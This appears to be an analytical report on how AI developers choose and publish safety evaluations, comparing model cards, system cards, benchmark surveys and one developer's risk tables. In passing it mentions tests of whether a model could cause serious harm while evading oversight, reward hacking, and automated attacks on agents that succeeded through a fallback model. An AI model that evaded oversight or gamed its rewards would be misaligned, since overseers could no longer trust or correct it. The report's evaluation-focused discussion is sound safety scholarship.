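# Why published AI safety work uses the evaluation methods it does

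## How safety tests are chosen and published: terms and competing explanations

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before release, and government institutes, non-profits and academics run their own tests. Some tests are quizzes that a script can mark in minutes. Others are trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help, and these can take months. Developers worried about the same harm may test for it in quite different ways, and they seldom explain publicly why they chose one method over another.

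An evaluation method is any such way of testing. A driver is a factor without which the developer would have chosen a different method. The developer may or may not mention the driver when explaining the choice afterwards.

### Where developers publish their tests

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document published with a model that gives its uses, limits and test results. They mainly wanted results broken down by group, because earlier research had found that commercial face recognition made more errors on darker-skinned women. They also wanted the card's author to explain why they chose particular measures over others and why they chose particular datasets, and they included a prompt for each in their template. Their two sample cards show how much the answers can vary. For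 a smile detector, the whole explanation of the test data is "Chosen as a basic proof-of-concept." For a classifier of toxic comments, they explained that they used artificial sentences because real comments direct a disproportionate share of abuse at certain groups.

The developer writes the model card, and nobody else has to check it. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that its accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, and suggested outside audits as a complement.

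The system card came from Meta. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* as a document covering all the components of a product and how they interact. Meta argued in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that the same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier alone leaves out much of what matters. Meta's pilot described how Instagram ranks its feed. Within a week, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) made a separate proposal under the same name in *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy*.

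The meaning of "system card" shifted when developers of large language models adopted the term. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) drew on both model cards and system cards, and discussed the model together with usage policies, access controls and monitoring. A system card now usually means a longer release document that covers a model together with its safeguards, risk assessments and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft puts similar material into "Transparency Notes", with no standard format among them.

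The developer also writes the system card, and most of the tests in it are first-party evaluation, meaning testing by the model's developer. Third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else, and some of it appears in system cards too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by the evaluation group Apollo Research. No journal referees a system card before it appears, and checking happens informally afterwards. Anthropic corrected several figures in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after release because they carried the wrong model's name. Outside readers also go through the cards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, worked through Anthropic's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), concentrating on what was new.

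A release announcement is the blog post or press release that presents a new model to the public. Companies write it for customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with abilities, speed and price, and gives safety one section; OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is laid out similarly. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 summarised the alignment result in a few lines and referred readers to the system card for the rest.

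Only research papers regularly face outside review before publication, and many authors post a preprint first. University researchers, non-profit organisations and company staff all write these papers. Review is slow by the field's standards. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) put the wait between submission deadline and publication at five to six months for the main conferences. They argue that announcements have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers establish how good a model is.

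### The main methods, from cheap to realistic

The multiple-choice benchmark is the cheapest method. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The model picks an option, a script checks it against the answer key, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. The score is only indirect evidence about harm, because people don't misuse models by giving them exams.

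Tests that score free answers come a step closer. The model replies to, say, a request for help with a crime, and a person or an automated judge (a language model or classifier that scores another model's answers) grades it. OpenAI built such tests for GPT-4, covering hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice.

In red teaming, people or models search for ways to make a system misbehave. They work without a fixed list of questions, so they can find problems that no benchmark author thought of. Their findings depend a good deal on who they are. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 and acknowledged that its selection favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

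An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and scores what the model does over many steps. Someone has to build the environment, and each attempt uses far more computation than answering a quiz question. In an automated behavioural audit, a second model plays users and sets up situations across many simulated conversations, and an automated judge scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deception and cooperation with misuse. An audit can test many situations with little human labour per conversation, but its usefulness depends on the simulated situations being believable and the judge being accurate.

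An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. It needs participants, a control group and a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. Most worries about misuse are about whether a person can do more harm with the model than without it, and an uplift trial comes closest to measuring this.

This ordering is rough. A panel of senior biologists may cost more than a simple agent task, and an agent task in a crude simulation may be less realistic than a good red-teaming session.

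With any method, the score also depends on elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or training to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic ran part of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version without safeguards because refusals were lowering the scores. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that leading models all score too high for it to distinguish them. And a test may lack construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. Both problems affected one test of covert influence campaigns in the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people the model was trying to influence were simulated.

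### Six explanations

A university group cannot pay for thousands of long agent tasks, and it cannot test a version of a model without safeguards unless the developer supplies one. Testers, especially those outside the companies, would therefore tend to use cheap methods that need only ordinary access.

Convention could have the same effect inside a rich company. A team reruns last year's tests because the code already works and because a new score is hard to interpret without an old one to compare it with. When the work is submitted as a paper, referees also ask for benchmarks they know, and researchers who expect this run those benchmarks in advance.

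The choice of tests also depends on which benchmarks already exist, as the first model cards show. Mitchell and colleagues thought skin type was relevant to a smile detector, but the public dataset had no labels for it, so they tested by age and gender. They also suspected that a dataset with skin type labels might not appear until reporting by group became standard practice, so the lack of data and the lack of a reporting convention can reinforce each other.

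One explanation, presumably the one developers would most like to be true, is that testers choose methods to fit the threat model. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI would contribute. Large developers tie theirs to a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required tests and safeguards. If this explanation is right, testers work out which step currently stops the attacker and test whether the AI removes that obstacle.

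The remaining explanation is commercial or legal incentive. Developers have some commercial reason to publish a model card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people download a model, but this doesn't show which tests a developer would include. On the legal side, Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wrote that many items "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong".

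However, commercial and legal motives can conflict. A marketing team wants to publish flattering results, while a lawyer may want unflattering ones on record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. That disclosure is consistent with legal caution but hard to explain by marketing alone.

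| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and access | Outsiders and small developers use cheap tests; a method spreads when its cost falls or companies open up access | Rich developers with full access still choose the cheap test; costs fall and practice stays the same |
| Company convention | A company repeats its tests from card to card; companies differ from each other more than their successive models do | A company replaces tests promptly when its models or risks change |
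| Reviewers' expectations | Refereed papers share a set of familiar benchmarks; authors add tests between the submitted and final versions | Unrefereed cards contain the same tests as refereed papers |
| Benchmark availability | Testing clusters on harms that already have a public benchmark, and begins soon after one appears | Developers build their own tests for uncovered harms, or ignore good public ones |
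| Fit to the threat model | Methods change when the threat model changes; developers drop tests that turn out not to track the harm | Developers keep using a test after others expose its flaws; one test serves for very different threats |
| Commercial or legal incentive | Good results go into announcements and bad ones into the card or nowhere; coverage changes when a law takes effect | Developers feature damaging results that no rule obliges them to publish; new laws leave coverage unchanged |

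### One decision, six different tests

Suppose a developer must judge whether a new model would help novices make a dangerous pathogen. If compute and access determine the choice of test, the developer runs a multiple-choice virology benchmark and has a result the same day. If the developer follows convention, it runs whatever it ran on the previous model so that it can compare the two scores. A team writing for referees would pick a public benchmark with a human baseline, run several models on it and report error bars. A team limited by availability would use the best existing biology benchmark, even if the questions were written to test experts' knowledge and the team is worried about novices.

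A developer that chooses tests to fit its threat model, and expects novices to fail at the laboratory bench, needs an uplift trial in which novices do practical work. This is more expensive than a written test, but a written test cannot show whether novices could carry out the procedures. A developer guided by legal exposure might keep careful records and bring in outside experts for red teaming, because a documented expert judgement is easier to defend later. A developer guided by commercial pressure would favour a test unlikely to produce an alarming number, or one unlikely to trigger safeguards that annoy paying customers.

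An outside reader has to infer why a developer chose a test from what the developer published. If the developer publishes a score on a virology benchmark, cost, convention and availability could each explain the choice, as could reviewers' expectations if the benchmark is well known. If the developer had published an uplift trial instead, cost would be a weaker explanation, but fit and legal caution would both remain possible.

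### Why the causes are hard to identify

An observation shifts the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how likely it is under each. If a low-budget team and a team following habit would each choose the virology benchmark 80% of the time, the ratio is 1, and seeing that choice leaves the odds unchanged, even if it appears in a thousand similar cards.

Companies' statements often leave the same ambiguity. Anthropic says that for models that do not push the frontier it may omit "high-effort forms of investigation, such as uplift trials", since these are unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is a sensible argument about fit, because a test that cannot change a decision has little value. It is also an argument about effort, because a company would not need to justify skipping a test that took no effort to run.

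Stated reasons are also weakened as evidence because developers write the card after they have chosen the tests, and they have an interest in making the choice look sound. The reasons may well be true, but some deserve more trust than others. OpenAI said it built its automated GPT-4 tests to speed up the evaluation of successive versions during training and to make models easier to compare. A company gains little by admitting that it chose tests for convenience, so this reason is more believable than a claim that the tests were scientifically well suited would be.

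Selection causes the most trouble for anyone who counts published tests. Baack and colleagues consider the benchmarks in release announcements a curated subset, unlikely to match what developers run internally. System cards are fuller, but they also leave things out, sometimes for good reasons. Meta, for example, warned in 2022 that too much detail could help attackers. Suppose a hypothetical developer runs 80 automated tests and 20 with human participants. Its system card includes half of the automated tests but only a quarter of the human ones, because those contain hazardous detail. Readers would then see 40 automated tests and 5 human ones, a ratio of eight to one, when the true ratio was four to one.

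A published test may not have mattered to the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations used to assess a capability level from "additional informational assessments". Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card included one biology test that the company said it would soon drop because it had come to doubt that the scores meant much. Even two companies that seem to have chosen the same test may not have done so. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers run the same benchmark in different versions, with different tools or settings.

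Better evidence comes from cases in which one possible driver changes while the others stay the same. Baack and colleagues describe a case close to this. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark in release announcements came after the report, whereas mentions should have fallen if developers chose benchmarks for their validity. This is decent evidence against fit as the main driver, at least for announcements. It is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark was new that year and its use was still spreading, so mentions might have risen faster without the criticism. The benchmark is also a test of general ability that companies cite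 to attract customers, and they may take more care over the safety tests in a system card.

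## Counts of the tests reported in model releases

Outsiders can count the tests reported in release documents, though they cannot watch developers choose those tests. Several groups have made such counts since 2024. Their results differ a lot, largely because they used different documents and different definitions of a safety test.

### Safety datasets in releases up to mid-2024

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) examined the 50 language models ranked highest on 25 July 2024 on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes between pairs of answers. The models came from 29 releases, all by companies. For each release, the researchers looked in the technical report, blog post or model card for a safety test with a numerical result.

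Of the 29 model releases, 16 reported at least one safety test result. The other 13 included GPT-4o, the strongest model in the sample, whose announcement mentioned safety measures but gave no figures. In 11 of the 16, the developer used private, undisclosed test data. The developers of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3 reported results on private data only.

Röttger and colleagues catalogued 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving safety, but only 14 of these appeared in the 29 releases, and six of the 14 appeared just once. The most common was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods and appeared in eight releases. BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, appeared in six, and no other dataset appeared in more than three.

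This is evidence that a lack of available benchmarks is not the main constraint on developers, though "14 out of 144" overstates the case. The catalogue runs to December 2024 and includes 59 datasets from that year, many of which came too late for the models in the sample. Also, 32 of the 144 had some main purpose other than evaluation. Still, the five most used datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022, and two of them, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, ask a model to complete a piece of text, which is not how people use a chatbot. Keeping those two makes sense for a developer that wants to compare its scores with older ones, but a developer choosing tests to fit its product would probably have replaced them.

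Röttger and colleagues also looked at nine popular collections of benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Together these used 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one collection. Most of the people who assemble such collections are not trying to sell a flagship model, so marketing can't fully explain why safety testing is so fragmented. Some of the fragmentation probably reflects real disagreement about what safety means.

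### Newer counts of shared benchmarks

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a more recent count. It records which of nine well-known capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks developers reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 63 possible model-benchmark pairs in each category, developers reported results for 36 in capability and five in responsible AI. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

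Stanford HAI cautions that developers run internal safety tests but don't disclose them on a common set of benchmarks. Grok 4.1's column in the responsible-AI grid, for example, is empty. But *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that the model's documentation concentrated heavily on refusals, resistance to adversarial prompts and dual-use risk. The empty column therefore means that nine particular benchmarks are missing, not that there was no safety testing.

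*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count. It pooled about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from leaderboards, testing tools and community contributions. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. The developer was the sole source in 15.1% of cases for agentic benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones, but in only 0.8% for safety benchmarks. So outsiders usually supply the scores for models on public safety benchmarks. The 0.8% probably understates developers' own safety testing, because a collection built this way will miss many tests that developers describe only in system cards. Still, it is consistent with the nearly empty grid from Stanford.

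The same data suggest that counts of benchmark names overstate how much testers agree. Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the maximum length of an answer, and found at least one missing from 96.5% of results. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider reported, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. So when two developers list the same benchmark, a reader usually cannot check whether they ran it the same way.

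### What developers cited in their 2025 announcements

Baack and colleagues made the most detailed count of release announcements. They chose 11 developers, seven American or European and four Chinese, and recorded by hand every benchmark in the main announcement for each of 139 model releases in 2025. They merged different sizes of the same model into one release and minor variants of a benchmark into one entry. Of the 139 releases, 112 cited at least one benchmark, and together they cited 231 different benchmarks.

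To rank these benchmarks, they needed a measure that one prolific developer could not dominate. They used the geometric mean of two counts:

popularity = √(number of developers citing it × number of releases citing it)

Suppose nine developers cite benchmark A in a total of 16 releases, while two developers that release models frequently cite benchmark B in 32. By a plain count of releases, B would look twice as popular as A. The score is √(9 × 16) = 12 for A and √(2 × 32) = 8 for B, so A ranks higher. This correction is useful because developers release models at very different rates. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the 28 models in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index that covers nine developers up to September 2026.

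AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was the most cited benchmark, appearing in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. It was followed by GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The fifteenth most cited benchmark appeared in only 16.0%.

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 of those (38.5% of the total) appeared in just one release. The other 57, about a quarter of the total, appeared in more than one release from the same developer, and these may reflect company convention. The count of 57 may be too high because Baack and colleagues treated variants such as Pro and Flash as separate releases, so some of the repetition may have happened within a single launch. It may also be too low because a benchmark that a developer first cited in December 2025 had hardly any time to reappear.

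Some developers also cite tests they wrote themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that the developer using them had wholly or partly created, ten of them OpenAI's. These make up at most about a quarter of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer cited, so most of the fragmentation comes from developers picking different tests from the many that other people have built.

The labels developers attach to benchmarks may reveal more about their motives. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". If a company keeps using a test but changes its description of what the test measures, at least one of those descriptions is probably not the reason it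 chose the test.

These counts cover only announcements, and mostly capability benchmarks. Baack and colleagues left out model cards because they wanted to study how developers advertise models to the public. They note that none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, harm or safety. This complicates the simplest commercial explanation, that developers put good results in the announcement and bad ones in the card, because they left out good safety scores too, even though those would be useful advertising. Developers may think customers don't care about safety scores, or they may prefer not to raise the subject in a product launch. Either way, how developers choose mathematics benchmarks is only indirect evidence of how they choose safety tests.

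### Whether criticism makes developers drop a benchmark

Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism does not seem to affect a benchmark's popularity much. Their main example is Humanity's Last Exam. Over 60% of its 2025 mentions came after FutureHouse reported errors in its chemistry and biology answers.

The conclusion may well be right, but two rough calculations weaken the case further. The benchmark came out in January 2025 and the criticism in July, so if mentions had been spread evenly over the rest of the year, about half would have come after the criticism. Just over 60% is only modestly more than that. The criticism also covered only biology and medicine, which make up 11% of the questions, and chemistry, which makes up 7%. An error rate of 29% in those subjects would affect about 5% of the whole benchmark (0.29 × 0.18 ≈ 0.05). A developer who read FutureHouse's report and assumed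 the other subjects were sounder could reasonably have decided that the overall score was still worth having.

MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is a second case. Other researchers had already shown that it contains many errors, including wrong answers in its key, but it still ranked tenth in 2025. It ranked first among fully open-source models and 35th among closed ones. The companies behind the closed models had mostly stopped reporting it, but the count can't show whether they stopped because of the errors or because the benchmark had become saturated.

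In both cases, criticism does not seem to have caused a visible collapse in how often developers cited the benchmark. It could easily have had a smaller effect, but detecting this would require knowing how often developers would have cited the benchmark without the criticism.

### Do cards cluster by habit or by house style?

If company convention drives the choice of tests, one developer's documents should resemble each other more than they resemble a rival's. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found a pattern of this kind. They studied the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026. They turned each card's text into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They plotted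 the cards on a map using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the cards differ most. They also grouped the cards using k-means, which sorts points around a chosen number of centres.

Several developers' model cards formed distinct groups, while those of many other developers were scattered across the map. A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords its card contained. Chae and colleagues attribute the groups to each company's practices, conventions and internal norms.

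The map is based on the wording of the model cards. A company's cards share a template, a licence paragraph and a description of the model family, so they appear close together whatever tests the company ran. The problem is worse because the sample includes many closely related models, with Alibaba's Qwen family alone supplying 19.2% of the 500. Cards for different sizes of one model are likely to be near-copies of each other, and near-copies provide very little evidence about whether a company repeats its tests from one generation to the next.

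The keyword counts have a similar weakness. Chae and colleagues built their keyword lists from a risk taxonomy by the US standards agency NIST, and counted a model card under a risk if it contained any word on that risk's list. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes every word beginning with "capabilit" or "danger". A card that praises a model's multilingual capabilities would therefore count as mentioning these risks. The study counted 256 models in this category, which is probably far more than the number whose developers tested for such risks.

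Model cards can also use different wording for the same content. Mamirov and colleagues surveyed 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and information about evaluation under 52. Two developers could therefore run identical tests and still be placed far apart on a map of card text.

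Someone would have to compare the tests themselves to separate habit from house style. If a developer lists 20 tests in one card, then keeps 16 and adds four new ones in the next, the two cards share 16 of 24 distinct tests, or 67%. If cards from two rival developers list 20 tests each and have five in common, they share 5 of 35, or 14%. A gap like this across many pairs would show that developers have their own testing habits, whatever template they use. Those habits might not be inertia, since a developer whose view of the threats hasn't changed has a good reason to keep its tests and would produce the same 67%. It would be more informative to look at cases where a developer has to decide which tests to keep after it revises its threat model or an outsider discredits one of its tests.

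No published count appears to make this comparison, but close readings of recent cards suggest that they differ in what the companies investigated as well as in style. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for five leading models. They found that Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised environmental footprint and safeguards, OpenAI's for GPT-5 relied on red teaming by several outside organisations, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) and the model's welfare. Campsie and colleagues reached a similar view from 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. Some cards reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. They add that a test used by only one company isn't necessarily a bad one, since companies often write new tests when existing ones miss a risk they care about.

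The Free Systems index lists seven Anthropic models released between April and September 2026. A team documenting a new model roughly every month will probably reuse most of its tests, even if it would prefer new ones, because it has no time to build and check a new set. This reuse would look like convention in the published record, although the cause would be a shortage of staff time.

### Why the counts disagree, and where they stop

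Taken at face value, the studies give wildly different answers to the question of how often developers report safety tests.

| Count | Documents | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | 29 leading releases, mid-2024 | Any numerical safety result | 16 of 29 releases |
| Baack and colleagues | 139 release announcements, 2025 | A benchmark addressing bias, harm or safety | 0 of 231 benchmarks |
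| Stanford HAI | Seven leading models | A result on one of nine chosen benchmarks | 5 of 63 possible entries |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 Hugging Face cards, 2025 | Safety evaluation at least mentioned | About 65 of 100 cards |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields in the card | 376 of 500 models |

Studies with looser standards tend to report higher figures. The figures are of little use for measuring change over time, because no two of these studies used both the same sample and the same definition. The counts also depend on how each study classifies benchmarks. Röttger and colleagues counted TruthfulQA as a safety dataset and noted that developers often present it as a test of capability. Stanford HAI put SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy, in its responsible-AI grid. SimpleQA was also the eighth most popular benchmark in the announcements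 studied by Baack and colleagues, but they classed it under factuality and found no safety benchmarks.

Checking only whether a document mentions a topic is an especially weak standard. Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models vote on how completely developers had documented 50 models, and xAI scored about 80%, near the top. But Campsie and colleagues regarded Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. Both assessments could be right, since a short card can mention every topic in a scoring scheme.

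Counts are good at measuring how concentrated and idiosyncratic the choice of tests is and, given several years of data, how long old tests persist. They are much worse at showing why developers chose those tests. For example, the 2024 count includes 11 releases with undisclosed safety data, but it doesn't distinguish between the possible reasons for keeping the data private. A developer might want to stop its test questions from leaking into training data and inflating later scores. It might have written them to match its own usage policy, which no public dataset covers. Or it might want to avoid a direct comparison with a competitor that would score better. The first two reasons are about fit and the third is commercial.

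## Reasons companies give in system cards and safety frameworks

Companies sometimes explain why they ran, changed or dropped a test. These explanations come from an interested party, but they are specific and have a date, so readers can compare them with what the company did next.

### Long cards, short cards and what a test result decides

Companies differ greatly in how much they explain. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted about 150 pages from Anthropic with a brief overview of Google's tests for Gemini 3 Pro. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card "stingy" next to Anthropic's. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic and Google called some tests informative but withheld the results.

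Page counts exaggerate the gap somewhat. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from four companies and found that Google had split its case for Gemini 3 Pro across several documents. In the short model card, Google stated that the model had reached none of the Critical Capability Levels, the danger thresholds in Google's safety framework, but did not give the argument for that conclusion. It defined the levels and explained its assessment in a separate report, which covers weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation.

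The companies also use test results in different ways. According to Samadi, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's risk in each area and used the highest rating as the overall one, which was medium because of persuasion. OpenAI called its results for the later o1 model a lower bound, since more prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability. Meta reported Muse Spark's risks before and after safeguards. It judged that the model without safeguards probably reached its high-risk category in chemistry and biology, and that the safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold.

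These decision rules affect which tests are worth running. If a model fails a quick test for a capability, that may be enough for the company to rule the capability out. Once models pass the quick tests, the company has to either find harder ones or assume that the model has the capability and focus on testing its safeguards. Meta took the second approach with Muse Spark, and Anthropic has done much the same for the lower of its two weapons thresholds.

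In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the new version put less weight on determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on assessing its overall risk. This gives the company more discretion, because its conclusion about risk doesn't have to rest on a single test.

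### What Anthropic runs for each kind of risk

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how thresholds, tests and verdicts fit together. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. To find out what the model could do, Anthropic mostly tested it as Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions.

| Risk | What Anthropic asks | Automated tests | Other evidence |
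|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Can the model significantly help people with basic technical training? | Two long virology tasks, a virology quiz with images, a DNA screening test | Red teaming |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Can it replace a world-leading specialist? | RNA sequence design, prediction of viral shell assembly | Expert red teaming, a team exercise |
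| Automated AI research | Can it replace research staff, or has it dramatically accelerated progress? | Diagnosis of past engineering problems, an index of many benchmarks | Staff experience, internal measures, an outside assessment |
| Cyberattacks | Can it run whole operations alone and develop novel attacks? | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym | Attempts to break the safeguards |
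| Misalignment | Could it do serious harm while evading oversight? | Behavioural audit, covert side tasks | Monitoring of internal use, analysis of the model's internal activity |

Some tests in the table fit their questions more closely than others. Anthropic describes ExploitBench as more informative than a pass-or-fail result because it divides exploiting a software flaw into 16 steps that a program can check. The test covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 steps in a single uninterrupted attempt.

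ExploitBench supplies the vulnerable software along with the patch that fixes it, so it measures how well a model exploits a known flaw. Anthropic's upper cyber tier, however, requires novel offensive capability and fully autonomous operations. Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability", and a high ExploitBench score could not show whether that was true.

### Reasons for adding, keeping and dropping tests

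Ten decisions about tests stand out in the card. Anthropic gave a specific reason for seven of them.

| Test | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suite of automated AI research tasks | Dropped | Recent models had passed the highest human scores on many of them |
| DNA screening test | Kept once more before retirement | Scores may not show whether a design would work |
| Virology quiz with images | Updated | Newer models have settings for thinking and effort |
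| RNA design | New measures added | They separate recent models better |
| RNA design | Old measures kept for the benchmark levels | Consistency with earlier cards and with the human participants |
| Attacks on agents | Production safeguards switched on | Results match what users experience |
| Cyber ability of Fable 5.1 | No results reported | Safeguards pass the requests to an older model, so the scores nearly match that model's |
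| Red teaming by Anthropic's STEM Fellows | Added | None |
| Two long virology tasks | Kept | None beyond relevance to CB-1 |
| Uplift trials | No separate results | None specific to this model |

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview card gave separate sections to two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biology scenarios. In September, for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic listed uplift trials among its methods but reported no separate results for one. Its general policy allows it to skip these trials for models that don't advance the frontier, but it described Mythos 5.1 as advancing the frontier in coding and problem-solving. It may have reasoned that the model's gains in biology were too modest to justify another trial, but it didn't say so.

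The companies don't cite cost as a reason. This is only weak evidence that cost didn't matter, because a company that dropped a safety test to save money probably wouldn't say so.

A better check is whether the company applies a reason consistently. If Anthropic drops tests because models now outperform people on them, it should drop other tests where they do. Yet it kept the virology quiz, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221. The cases differ in that Anthropic compared the AI research tasks with the best human score and the quiz with an average one, but outperforming people clearly isn't enough to get a test dropped. The quiz probably stays in the card partly because it costs little to run and partly because its scores can be compared with earlier ones.

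Anthropic's explanation for retiring the DNA screening test is easier to accept. It acknowledged that the automatic grader might reject valid approaches and pass designs that wouldn't work biologically. It also announced the retirement in advance, so readers can check whether later cards drop the test.

The stated reason for testing with production safeguards switched on is to match what users experience. This reason looks genuine, because the tests exposed a weakness that testing Fable 5.1 alone would have hidden. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) goes through the results in detail. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, they usually pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which is more vulnerable to attack. In one test with a strong automated attacker, this happened to 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 answers that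 Fable 5.1 gave itself.

### From the weapons thresholds to a verdict

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model crosses it by being able to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit.

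For CB-1, Anthropic observes that making a weapon takes many difficult steps, and it tests the model on some of them. It treats a score above 0.80 on the two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the DNA screening test, the model met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten, but even the "low concern" level requires meeting them for all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold".

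These scores were very unlikely to change the decision, because Anthropic had already chosen to treat earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities and would have had little reason to remove the protections from a generally stronger model over a low score. Anthropic skips uplift trials on the grounds that they are unlikely to change the risk assessment, but that argument applies equally well to these automated tests, which it still runs. The tests may help it track trends, but the simplest explanation for the different treatment is the effort each method takes.

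The CB-2 tests are harder. In one, the model receives measurements of RNA sequences without being told what they represent, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 leading US professionals in the field. Mythos 5.1 scored above their 75th percentile, which was Anthropic's first benchmark level. In the other test, the model predicts which modified viral shells will assemble correctly. Its predictions from its own knowledge were more accurate than those from simple use of a specialised protein model. Both tests use unpublished data, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

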